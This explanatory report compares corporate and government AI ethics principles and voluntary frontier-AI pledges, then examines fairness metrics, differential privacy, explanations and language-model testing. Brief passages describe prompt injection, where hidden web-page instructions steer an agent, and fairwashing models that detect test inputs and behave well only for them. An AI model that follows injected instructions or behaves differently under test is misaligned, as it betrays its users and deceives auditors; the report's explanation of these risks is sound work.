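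The White House agreement is only morally binding, but the state laws carry fines. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published framework. New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation. If Anthropic or Google wrote the agreement's four layers into the framework it publishes in California, those commitments could become legally binding there. The fines are small for companies of this size, however. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding on the day it signed the agreement.

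### The case for voluntary pledges and the case against

Speed is the clearest advantage of a pledge. The six companies signed on the day of their meeting with Trump and are due to have all four layers in place about four months later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, a year before it takes effect, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. Technical change can also make a proposed law outdated while legislators are still discussing it. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that new technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of a House task force on AI.

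The other main argument is expertise. Trump said it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. Developers can see training runs and internal tests that no regulator sees, so they are well placed to judge which controls are practical. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the agreement "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions open.

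A joint pledge may also reduce the competitive pressure to weaken safeguards, which a single company's framework cannot do. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Companies that all accept the same controls have less reason to fear that caution will put them at a disadvantage. But each would need to know that the others were complying, and the agreement has no enforcer to verify this.

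Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between AI developers would reduce the risks, because the American public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, head of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, approved of the Dumfries House Principles, according to Thesis9, but said that companies could not go on acting as if they alone decided what happens. Developers had also made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 but kept them unevenly.

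If the report about OpenAI is accurate, it weakens the argument from expertise, because the company had people who understood the danger and their managers overrode them. Outside evaluators and an independent committee could correct for that if they can publish their findings or delay a release. A court backed the outside checks on Meta's housing ads, but the White House agreement has no comparable enforcement.

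Some of the companies involved now want more than pledges. Microsoft argues that governments should test the most advanced models before release and that this testing should now be mandatory. It also wants a discussion of whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits. LaCasse reports that Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates sent Congress an open letter proposing a separate AI regulator on the day Ditchley published its principles. By contrast, in 2017 the industry's trade body urged governments to be cautious about passing any new law on AI.

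## The seven principles compared across the sets

The 2026 pledges contain little about privacy or fairness between groups, but the older sets have gaps too. None of the seven principles appears in all eight texts in the table below. "Alone" means a principle has its own heading, and "Merged" means it shares a heading or appears only under a heading about something else.

| Principle | Microsoft | Google 2018 | Google 2025 | IBM | AWS | Meta | NIST | Dumfries House |
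|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Merged with safety | Merged with social benefit | Absent | Absent | Merged with robustness | Merged with safety | Alone | Absent |
| Accountability | Alone | Alone | Merged | Absent | Absent | Merged with governance | Merged with transparency | Alone |
| Fairness | Alone | Alone | Merged | Alone | Alone | Merged with inclusion | Alone | Absent |
| Safety | Merged with reliability | Alone | Merged | Absent | Alone | Merged with robustness | Alone | Merged with honesty |
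| Security | Merged with privacy | Merged with safety | Merged | Merged with robustness | Merged with privacy | Merged with privacy | Merged with resilience | Absent |
| Interpretability | Merged with transparency | Merged with accountability | Absent | Alone | Alone | Merged with transparency | Alone | Absent |
| Privacy | Merged with security | Alone | Merged | Alone | Merged with security | Merged with security | Alone | Absent |

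Microsoft doesn't name accuracy or interpretability among its six principles, so its cells for those two are based on its Responsible AI Standard. Google's 2025 cells are marked "merged" because the company put nearly everything it kept about preventing harm under one heading, "responsible development and deployment".

Fairness has its own heading in five of the eight texts, more than any other principle. Only NIST gives accuracy a heading, and no text has a heading for security alone. The Microsoft, Meta, NIST and 2018 Google texts cover all seven principles in some form, while the Dumfries House Principles cover two.

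### What the large studies counted

Academics have made the same comparison on a larger scale. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents, labelled their passages by hand and grouped the labels into 11 principles. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, a document qualified if it was issued by an institution, referred to AI in its title or description, and expressed a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, which ruled out anything published only in Chinese. Companies wrote 19 of the documents and government agencies wrote 18. The United States and Britain accounted for 34, and African and South American countries for none.

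*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sorts the contents of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023), by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, identifies 17 recurring principles in 200 documents. The table gives the share of documents that mention each of the five most common subjects.

| Study | Documents | Transparency | Fairness | Privacy | Accountability | Safety and security |
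|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87% | 81% | 56% | 71% | 71% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 94% | 100% | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 83% | 76% | 69% | 67% | 78% |

The figures for privacy range from 56% to 97%, probably in large part because the researchers chose their documents differently. Fjeld and colleagues picked well-known sets of general principles. Jobin and colleagues also included papers on single topics, such as a Finnish ministry's report on AI and work, whose writers had less reason to bring up privacy.

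Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) contains similar results. The published version covers 22 guidelines. In an early version, 17 guidelines dealt with privacy, 17 with fairness and 15 with transparency, but only eight with educating the public about AI and four with certifying AI products. Hagendorff argued that the popular principles are the ones engineers can most easily treat as technical problems.

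All these percentages depend on how the researchers grouped the words. Jobin and colleagues counted "interpretability" and "disclosure" as the same principle, transparency, so a company that tells people they are talking to a chatbot counts the same as one that promises reasons for every decision. Jobin and colleagues also put the right to challenge a decision under justice, whereas Google put it under accountability. Roger Clarke, who scored 22 documents, used a list of 50 principles instead of Jobin's 11. *Responsible AI: Portraits with Intelligent Bibliometrics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists 13, but it lists fairness, "unbias" and non-discrimination separately, and does the same with explainability and intelligibility.

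### Accuracy under other names

The closest Microsoft and Meta come to accuracy is promising that their systems will work well. Microsoft includes this under "reliability", which is not quite the same as accuracy, since a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but inaccurate. AWS addresses accuracy more directly by using "veracity" to mean correct outputs, though it sets no required level of correctness.

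Google's 2018 principles include "scientific excellence", which Google explained as open inquiry, rigour, integrity and sharing knowledge. These standards concern how researchers work, so a laboratory could meet all of them and still release a model that is often wrong, as long as it had measured the errors honestly. The word "accurate" occurs only under social benefit, where Google promised to strive to make accurate information readily available, a commitment more relevant to a search engine than to a model that scores loan applicants.

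Accuracy is also uncommon as a principle in the larger studies. It is not among the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues identified, or among the labels they grouped into those principles. Fjeld and colleagues found it in 19% of their documents, under the theme of professional responsibility. Most of these documents were written before chatbots that invent facts came into wide use, and Corrêa and colleagues, writing later, did list truthfulness as a principle. But truthfulness covers only part of accuracy, because a system that predicts who will repay a loan can be badly wrong without stating anything false.

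### Who is accountable, and to whom

Suppose a council's software wrongly stops a man's housing benefit. He might want the name of the person responsible, a fresh decision, an explanation, or the money he lost. Each is a form of accountability that at least one organisation has promised, but no set in the table offers all four.

Microsoft has relied mainly on internal bodies, the Aether committee and the Office of Responsible AI. In its 2020 summary, Microsoft called this "ecosystem" an important feature of its approach, "rather than a single organization or individual leading this work". Spreading the work brings in more expertise and makes it harder for one manager to ignore a problem, but outsiders then have more trouble finding out who should have prevented a particular mistake. The Standard later required teams to name the people who will oversee each system, which partly fixes this,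 but only inside the company.

In 2018, Google offered "appropriate" opportunities for appeal, which would have been more useful to the man whose benefit stopped. Meta promised reliable processes and a way for people to step in, but its pillar doesn't mention appeals. NIST pairs accountability with transparency, so he could at least expect information. AWS has no accountability dimension. Its closest is "governance", which means spreading good practice among the companies that supply and use AI. It doesn't make anyone answerable to him. None of IBM's five pillars covers accountability.

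The Dumfries House Principles limit human accountability to cases "where stakes are ultimate". John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, interpreted them more broadly when the Ditchley Foundation published them. He said that putting them into practice means being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. A developer that did this would need to name several people, because the engineer who chose the training data may have left before a council bought the software.

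None of the eight texts promises compensation. By contrast, a bill introduced in Brazil in 2023 listed "full reparation for damage" among its principles, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* of international examples.

Jobin and colleagues found that documents rarely define responsibility or accountability, even when they use the phrase "responsible AI". Some hold developers responsible, others designers, institutions or the whole industry. The documents also differ on whether the responsible party must be human. Zeng and colleagues point out that the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence wrote that an AI must follow its guidelines "in the same manner as the members" if it is to become a member of society. Most other documents say that people must always answer for what machines do, which seems the safer rule because a company that could blame its software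 would have less reason to test it.

### How much each body promises on fairness

The promises on fairness differ in strength.

- Microsoft and Meta describe a result: their systems should treat people equitably or fairly.
- Google in 2018 promised an effort, to "seek to avoid" unjust effects. In 2025 it shortened this to avoiding unfair bias.
- NIST asks organisations to manage harmful bias, which implies that some of it will remain.
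- AWS promises only to consider a system's effects, and IBM sets itself no duty.

If an outsider showed that a product worked much worse for women than for men, Microsoft and Meta would have failed to meet their own principle, but AWS and IBM might not have. Critics can hold Microsoft to a stronger promise than Amazon's, but such a promise is easy to write and doesn't make Microsoft's products fairer.

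Google was more open than most about whose idea of fairness it meant to apply. In 2018 it admitted that telling fair from unfair bias is not always simple and "differs across cultures and societies". This leaves Google to decide which local view to follow in each market. NIST dealt with the same difficulty by letting each organisation set the limits.

Jobin and colleagues also found that companies write about discrimination much less often than about fairness or bias. They did not test why. One possible reason is that discrimination is illegal and can lead to lawsuits, while engineers can describe bias as a fault in the data and try to reduce it.

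The Dumfries House Principles apply "fairly" to the sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, which is not unusual. Jobin and colleagues found documents in which justice means fair access to AI, data or the benefits of AI, and they counted these with documents about bias. Their figure of 81% for fairness therefore covers concerns about both biased hiring tools and poor countries falling behind.

### Safety and security, together and apart

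A system can be secure without being safe. A hospital's diagnostic model, for example, can resist every attacker and still harm patients through an ordinary mistake.

Microsoft, AWS and Meta pair security with privacy. This suits attacks that steal records, but an attacker may instead want to change what a model does. For example, someone can hide instructions in a web page to make an AI agent buy the wrong product without seeing anyone's private information. AWS covers some of these attacks under veracity and robustness, where it asks for correct outputs even when someone feeds the system hostile inputs. IBM pairs security with robustness. NIST pairs security with resilience, so organisations also have to plan how to recover from a successful attack.

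Google's 2018 wording is odder. It mentioned security under safety, as a set of practices "to avoid unintended results that create risks of harm", but attackers intend the results of their attacks. Google did security work against deliberate attacks in 2018, though its AI principles did not mention that work.

The sets also differ in whom their safety principles protect. Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*, define the principle as prioritising the safety of users. A self-driving car that protected its passengers and endangered pedestrians would meet that definition but not NIST's, which is not limited to users. The Dumfries House text, as quoted by ABC News, also covers "potential existential risks", which are far larger dangers than any Microsoft had in mind when it wrote about reliability and safety in 2018.

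Jobin and colleagues count safety and security under non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm. In the documents they reviewed, harm most often means discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. So some of the 71% in the safety column may come from documents whose writers were mainly thinking about fairness or privacy.

### When transparency replaces interpretability

IBM, AWS and NIST treat explanation and disclosure as separate duties. Meta combines them, and the Dumfries House Principles say only that AI should be "transparent by design". Google dropped its promise of explanations in 2025.

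Transparency is a weaker promise than explainability, because a company can keep it without being able to explain any of its system's outputs. The documents differ on what to disclose. Jobin and colleagues found proposals to publish source code, how data are used, a system's limits, the evidence for using it, who is responsible for it and how much was invested in it. Non-profits and data protection offices were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

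A promise of explainability can be vague as well. Baker and Xiang distinguish local explanations, which account for a single output, from global ones, which describe how a model generally reaches its decisions. A loan applicant might learn from a global explanation that the bank's model gives most weight to income and existing debts, but she would need a local one to learn that it turned her down because of a missed payment in March. They also point out that a customer may not understand an explanation that satisfies a developer. AWS defines explainability as "understanding and evaluating system outputs" and does not specify who has to understand them, so explanations that only its engineers can follow would meet the definition.

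Baker and Xiang also argue that explainability should be the foundation of responsible AI rather than one pillar among several, because explanations help people check a system's fairness, safety and robustness. NIST puts validity at the base instead, and has the better case. Buolamwini and Gebru found large gaps in the accuracy of facial analysis software by counting its mistakes, without any explanation of how it worked. That was enough to show that the products were unfair, though an explanation would have helped to find the cause.

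### Privacy as consent or as protection

Google's 2018 privacy principle was the most specific because it included notice and consent. IBM promises privacy protection only in general terms, and AWS's dimension covers models as well as data. Because models are company property, part of this dimension protects AWS and its customers from theft.

Combining privacy with security in one principle makes it easier to overlook data that a company should never have collected, because consent has to come before collection and a security team usually starts work afterward. Excellent security would not have made up for the missing consent behind IBM's Diversity in Faces collection.

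The documents that Jobin and colleagues read often leave privacy undefined. Some treat it as a value to uphold and others as a right to protect. A company can weigh a value against profit or convenience much more freely than it can a right. Zeng and colleagues found in 2018 that companies mentioned privacy and security less than other writers of principles did, and suggested that both were sensitive subjects for companies. Their keyword search included only ten company documents, so the finding is weak evidence about motives.

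### What the sets add and what they leave out

Several sets go beyond the seven principles. Microsoft and Meta add inclusion, which covers whether people can use a product at all. A speech recognition system that works equally well for men and women may still be useless to someone with a severe stammer. AWS lists human control as "controllability", while Microsoft, Meta and Google's 2018 principles include it under accountability. Fjeld and colleagues found human control in 69% of the documents they studied.

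Only the Dumfries House Principles mention the environment in a headline. Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in only 14 of 84 earlier documents, and called the omission particularly problematic because AI needs so much energy. The later backlash against data centres suggests they were right to worry.

Three subjects are mostly missing.

*Labour.* The Dumfries House text looks forward to more fulfilling work but has no heading about people who lose their jobs, only a general wish to share burdens fairly. None of the other seven texts has such a heading either. Jobin and colleagues found solidarity, which mostly concerns workers and the social safety net, in only six documents. UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, published principles in 2017 that called for employers to consult workers before introducing AI and for a "just transition" for those whose jobs disappear.

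*Market power.* In the Dumfries House Principles, power "carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". A company with nearly the whole market could meet that principle by answering for its actions while keeping its market share. The Pro-Human AI Declaration has a section on avoiding the concentration of power itself. A coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups announced the declaration in March 2026 (Hardin, 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*).

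*A right to refuse.* The declaration in *Say No To Reckless AI*, from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, says people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". No company in the table promises anyone a human alternative. AWS comes closest by referring to letting people make informed choices about dealing with an AI system, but that helps a job applicant little if every employer uses the same software. An appeal is different because it comes after the AI system has made its decision. Fjeld and colleagues found a right to opt out of automated decisions in 8% of the documents they studied.

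Daniel Schiff and three colleagues compared 112 documents for *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021). Documents from governments and non-profits generally covered more topics than those from companies, engaged more with law and came out of more participatory processes. Companies concentrated on problems that affect their customers and have technical remedies. Governments paid particular attention to economic growth and unemployment.

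A serious promise on any of the missing subjects could reduce sales. A company could offer every customer a human alternative without waiting for a law, but it would have to pay the staff. Companies can reasonably defend the omissions by saying that parliaments make labour and competition law, and that few people would trust a dominant firm to limit its own market share. But parliaments also make law on privacy and discrimination, and companies wrote principles on both.

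### Whether shared words help

The large studies found broad agreement on a few words, but critics doubt that the agreement goes beyond the words. Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, warned in 2019 against celebrating a consensus on principles that "hide deep political and normative disagreement" (quoted by Zhang and colleagues). For example, two governments can both endorse fairness when one means equal treatment and the other means extra help for a disadvantaged group, and they discover the disagreement only when they have to decide who gets a university place.

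Jobin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the documents themselves. Writers who used the same word differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to achieve it. Their remedies could also conflict. For example, some documents recommended ever larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, while others recommended giving individuals more control over their data.

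Zeng and colleagues noticed that people ask for transparency both to check that a decision was fair and to find out why a system failed. The Asilomar principles of 2017 have a separate principle for each, "judicial transparency" and "failure transparency", but most other sets combine them. A court reviewing a prison sentence needs reasons that the defendant can challenge, whereas engineers investigating a crash need detailed logs that a defendant probably couldn't read.

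Restating a principle can also change its meaning. NIST's final characteristic is "fair, with harmful bias managed". The survey by Gadekallu and colleagues gives this as "fairness with zero negative biases", and omits safety from its list of what NIST asks for. These are probably slips, but a manager who relied on the survey would aim for an impossible standard of fairness and might not test for safety.

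The reply to the critics is that shared words are a start, and that law also relies on broad terms. Courts have spent well over a century deciding what "reasonable care" requires of drivers, doctors and manufacturers, and the phrase is useful because it is open enough to apply to all of them. Zeng and colleagues argue that no single set is complete and that people should link the sets into one framework, which is far easier when the sets share a vocabulary. Jobin and colleagues favour harmonising the documents through standards and cooperation between governments, but without erasing real differences between cultures.

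Both sides can point to cases in their favour. The US Justice Department and Meta defined fairness in housing ads using eight percentages, so everyone involved knew what the word meant. They could do this because Meta had agreed to a settlement that a court would enforce. Where nobody outside a company has such authority, the company interprets its own words. The EU's AI Act uses the word "appropriate" about accuracy, and Google's 2018 principles used it about appeals. A court can eventually rule on what the Act requires, but only Google could decide what its own promise meant, and it deleted that promise in 2025.

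## What the principles require when measured, and where they conflict

An engineer testing the bank's loan model before launch needs a number for "appropriate" accuracy before a court defines the term, which can take years. Someone has to choose that number. Researchers have proposed measures for most of the technical principles, but a model that improves on one measure often gets worse on another. The best-known conflict is between two measures of the same principle, fairness.

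### Three measures of fairness

Suppose the model flags applicants it predicts will default, and the bank refuses everyone flagged. The bank tests the model on past loans, where it knows who repaid, and compares the results for two ethnic groups. It could look for any of three kinds of equality.

- *Equal selection rates*: the model flags the same share of each group.
- *Equal error rates*: the model makes both kinds of mistake equally often in each group. The false positive rate is the share of people who repaid whom the model flagged. The false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom it missed.
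- *Equal predictive value*: among the people the model flags, the same share of each group did default.

Equal selection rates are the easiest fairness measure to check, because the tester doesn't need to know which borrowers repaid. Testers usually allow some difference between groups. One version in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) sets a minimum for one group's rate divided by the other's, and a minimum of 80% matches the 80% rule in US discrimination law. But a bank could equalise the rates by refusing reliable borrowers at random in the group with fewer defaults, which would help nobody. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the measure suitable for hiring and admissions, where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predictions of crime.

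Of the other two measures, the false positive rate matters to a reliable borrower, who wants to know how likely the model is to refuse her by mistake. The predictive value matters to a loan officer looking at a flag, who wants to know how likely it is to be right.

### Why equal error rates and equal predictive value conflict

Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who default. Write PPV for the predictive value of a flag, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. Chouldechova showed that in any group

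FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN default, and the model flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who repay gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a flag has a predictive value of 0.8 in both groups, and the model misses 20% of defaulters in each. The groups differ only in their default rates, which are 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

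| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defaulters | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Reliable borrowers flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Predictive value | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/200 = 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B, although flagged borrowers are equally likely to default in both groups. The bank can close the gap only by giving up another kind of equality. It could flag 120 more reliable borrowers in group B, which would raise that group's false positive rate to 0.20, but then only half of the people flagged in group B would default. Or it could flag far fewer people in group A, but lowering that group's false positive rate to 0.05 while keeping the predictive value at 0.8 would mean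 missing 80% of the group's defaulters.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that scores expressing a probability can meet three fairness conditions together only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. In lending, the first condition is that a score of 30% means a 30% chance of default in each group. The second is that people who will default get the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who will repay do too. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so a bank that replaced its model with experienced loan officers would face the same conflict.

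### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, Northpointe's software for scoring criminal defendants from 1 to 10 by how likely they are to reoffend. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 ProPublica obtained two years of the county's scores and checked which defendants the police had arrested again within two years. The table comes from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts scores of 5 or more as high risk.

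| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, scored low / high | 990 / 805 | 1,139 / 349 |
| Rearrested, scored low / high | 532 / 1,369 | 461 / 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value of a high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS software was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high score. Northpointe replied, as quoted in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), that a given score meant "roughly the same chance of recidivism, regardless of race". Both described the same data correctly. Northpointe had assessed the scores from the perspective of a judge using them, and ProPublica answered that things looked very different to defendants whom the software had wrongly classed as future criminals.

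In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value (0.61) and false negative rate (0.37) for both groups, the formula would still give false positive rates of about 0.42 for Black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in base rates. *Fairness in machine learning* argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all.

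The gap can still do harm. Chouldechova calculated the effect of courts giving a longer penalty to everyone with a high score. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, the average penalty would be longer for Black defendants than for white defendants. The difference would equal the extra penalty for a high score multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high score added 12 months, these Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average.

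The base rates are open to doubt. They count arrests, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference reflects policing. ProPublica's data also contained an error that inflated the overall rate to 45.1%, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects to 36.2%. The correction changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

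### How much the conflict matters in practice

Few organisations need exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that a gap of two, five or even ten percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They found that if small gaps are allowed, many possible models come close to equality on false positives, false negatives and predictive value all at once, even when base rates differ moderately. Their experiments on five real datasets supported this. Coming close on all three was often easier when the organisation could select only a few people, for example because it had few loans or interviews to offer.

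An example shows why tolerance helps so much. If two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, predictive values of 0.82 and 0.78, and false negative rates of 0.22 and 0.18, the formula gives false positive rates of 0.17 and 0.15. The base rates differ by ten points, but none of the other three measures differs by more than four.

Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved that models can get arbitrarily close to equality on all three of their conditions only as the data approach one of the two special cases. This is compatible with the findings of Bell and colleagues, who allowed a difference of five points, which is far from zero. The conflict is therefore serious when base rates are far apart, as in the table of loans, and often manageable when they are close. A bank can work out from its own records which situation it is in before it builds a model.

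### Privacy as a limit on one person's influence

Privacy is harder to measure than fairness, because a company may not learn that its model has revealed something until someone exploits it. The leading approach, differential privacy, limits in advance how much any one person's data can affect the result. Meta's housing ad system adds noise to its totals for this reason. In the standard definition, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, use, a procedure M is differentially private if

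Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M might be the process of training the loan model, which must include some randomness. The datasets d and d′ are identical except for one person's record, and S is a set of possible results. Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. The condition must hold for every such pair of datasets and every S.

The parameter ε (epsilon) controls how much difference one record can make. Suppose a result has a 10% chance if the bank leaves Maria's record out. Including her record can raise that chance to at most about 11% if ε is 0.1, and about 27% if ε is 1. If ε is 6, the limit is above 100%, so it gives no protection in this example, though it still limits results that were very unlikely to begin with. The parameter δ (delta) is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail, often around one in a million. Each new analysis of the same data uses up some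 of a fixed total of ε, the "privacy budget", and the analyses must stop when it runs out.

A supplier's claim that its software is differentially private means little without the value of ε. NIST issued guidelines in 2025 to help buyers evaluate such claims, because suppliers had no common standard and might promise, for example, that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database.

The most common way to train a neural network privately adds two steps to ordinary training, which calculates a correction to the model for each record. The private method shrinks any correction above a set size, then adds random noise to the combined corrections. Both steps hide individuals, but they also hide small groups. If only a few records in a batch come from a minority, the model needs large corrections from those records to learn anything about that minority, and the private method shrinks them.

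Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this with a standard set of handwritten digits. They cut the number of eights from 5,851 to 500, then trained one model normally and another with differential privacy (ε = 6.23).

| Digit | Accuracy with normal training | Accuracy with private training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (common) | 99% | 98% |
| 8 (rare) | 97% | 77% |

Shortening the corrections without adding noise reduced accuracy on the eights only to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining the two steps. A private model trained to classify gender from photographs of 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones also lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces.

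Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, explain the effect mathematically for a small network, where the noise obscures features that are weak or rare in the data. They also prove that the noise makes the model easier to fool with slightly altered inputs, so a gain in privacy can reduce security. A common remedy is to train the model first on public data and then privately on the sensitive data, but Xu and Chen found that this may not help if the two kinds of data differ a lot.

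Privacy protections do not always harm small groups the most. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a case in which private training reduced accuracy more for men, although the ordinary model was less accurate for women. *SoK* (2023), a survey of such conflicts by Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, describes a study of school funding based on noisy census figures, in which small districts often got too much money and large ones too little. A company that trains models privately should therefore measure the effect on each group instead of assuming it.

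Strict privacy is also provably incompatible with strict fairness. If δ is zero, any model that one dataset could produce must also be possible from every other dataset. But a guarantee of fairness rules out every model that would be unfair on the data at hand, and nearly every model would be unfair on some dataset. The only models left are those that give everyone the same answer, which are useless to a bank. As with the measures of fairness, a little tolerance makes a compromise possible, and the loss of fairness shrinks as the dataset grows.

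Making a model fairer can also weaken privacy. When engineers force a model to fit a small group as well as a large one, each record from the small group has more influence on the model. An attacker can then tell more easily whether a particular member of that group was in the training data. For a loan model, this could reveal that someone had once borrowed from the bank.

### Explaining a decision and testing the explanation

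A bank can make its decisions understandable by using a model simple enough to read. Baker and Xiang give the example of decision trees, which resemble flowcharts. A tree might check whether an applicant has missed a payment in the past year, then whether their debts exceed half their income, before refusing or approving the application. Logistic regression with few inputs is also readable, because it gives each input a fixed weight. These models often perform worse on complicated data, and they become hard to follow as the number of inputs grows.

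The alternative is to keep a complex model and explain it afterwards. Many methods do this by feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed. Permutation importance measures each input's contribution to the model as a whole. The tester shuffles the values of one input, such as income, among the applicants and measures how much the errors increase. This can mislead when two inputs carry much the same information, because the model can rely on one when the other is shuffled, so the errors barely change.

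A method called SHAP, which uses arithmetic from game theory, can also explain a single decision. Suppose the average applicant scores 70 for likelihood of repaying, and one applicant scores 40. Her score would be 50 based only on her missed payment and 64 based only on her short time in her job. For each fact, SHAP averages the effect of adding it first and the effect of adding it second.

missed payment = ½ × [(50 − 70) + (40 − 64)] = −22

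short time in job = ½ × [(64 − 70) + (40 − 50)] = −8

The two contributions add up to the 30 points by which she fell short of the average. A dozen inputs have thousands of combinations, so software usually estimates the result.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model did. One test treats the explanation as a small model, such as "refuse anyone who missed a payment", and counts how often it agrees with the real model on similar applicants. But an explanation can pass this test and still be wrong. If the real model relies on postcodes, and people in some postcodes have missed more payments, the rule about payments will match most of its decisions even though missed payments didn't cause them. Ferry and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers built misleading explanations of this kind that made users trust the models more.

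A stricter test changes one input and leaves the rest alone. If the bank changes the applicant's payment record to a clean one, keeps her postcode the same, and the model still refuses her, missed payments were not enough to explain the refusal. A company can defeat even this test. Researchers have built models that detect the artificial cases and give harmless answers to them, while discriminating against real applicants. Producing fair-looking explanations for an unfair model is called fairwashing. Auditors have particular trouble detecting it when they can reach the model only over the internet, which is how the MIT researchers tested facial analysis.

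A readable model avoids this problem because it needs no separate explanation, but it gives up some fairness. Ferry and colleagues cite a proof that, for any substantial simplification that ignores group membership, some more complex model would be both more accurate and fairer between groups. The proof shows only that such a model exists, and a bank may not be able to find it. Auditors can also spot unfairness more easily in a readable model.

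Explanations can also reveal private data. Some methods justify a decision by showing the most influential past cases, which may be real customers' records. An attacker who requests many such explanations can recover much of the training data. Attributions reveal less, but an attacker can still use them to guess whose records were in the training data. A model is usually more confident about records it was trained on, so the attributions for those records tend to vary less from one input to another. Members of minorities face a higher risk because their records are more unusual. Even a decision tree retains some information about the people whose data it was built from.

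Adding noise to explanations reduces the leaks but makes the explanations worse, especially for small groups, which need the most noise. The borrowers with the most reason to suspect discrimination may therefore get the least reliable explanation of why the bank refused them.

### Accuracy, safety and security in language models

The loan model gives one kind of answer, and the bank eventually learns whether that answer was right. A language model can produce a legal summary, a medical explanation or a computer program, so no single error rate covers everything it does. Testers choose a set of tasks and measure the model's performance on each one separately.

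Google's FACTS Leaderboard, a factuality test from November 2025, measures accuracy with questions about images, facts the model must find with a search engine, facts it must know without tools, and the contents of long documents. A model can do well on one kind of question and badly on another. For example, it may summarise a contract correctly but invent a court case when it has no document to work from.

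The scoring rule matters as much as the questions. Suppose two models are each asked 1,000 questions. One answers all of them and gets 700 right. The other declines 300, gets 650 right and gets 50 wrong. The first gives more correct answers, but also six times as many wrong ones. A quiz player might prefer the first model, but a hospital should prefer the second. A company that reports only the share of all questions answered correctly favors the first.

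Safety tests rely heavily on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Google uses it to find risks that standard tests might miss, so its testers improvise instead of following a fixed list. This makes it hard to estimate a failure rate from the results. If 300 attacks all fail, the 95% confidence limit on the success rate of such attacks is about 1%. That estimate holds only if the 300 resemble what real attackers will try, and attackers look for whatever the testers overlooked. A system with a million users could receive thousands of attacks a day, so some could succeed even at a rate below 1%.

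Agents have made prompt injection a central security problem. A language model reads its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as the same kind of text, so an agent asked only to summarise a page may follow a command hidden in it.

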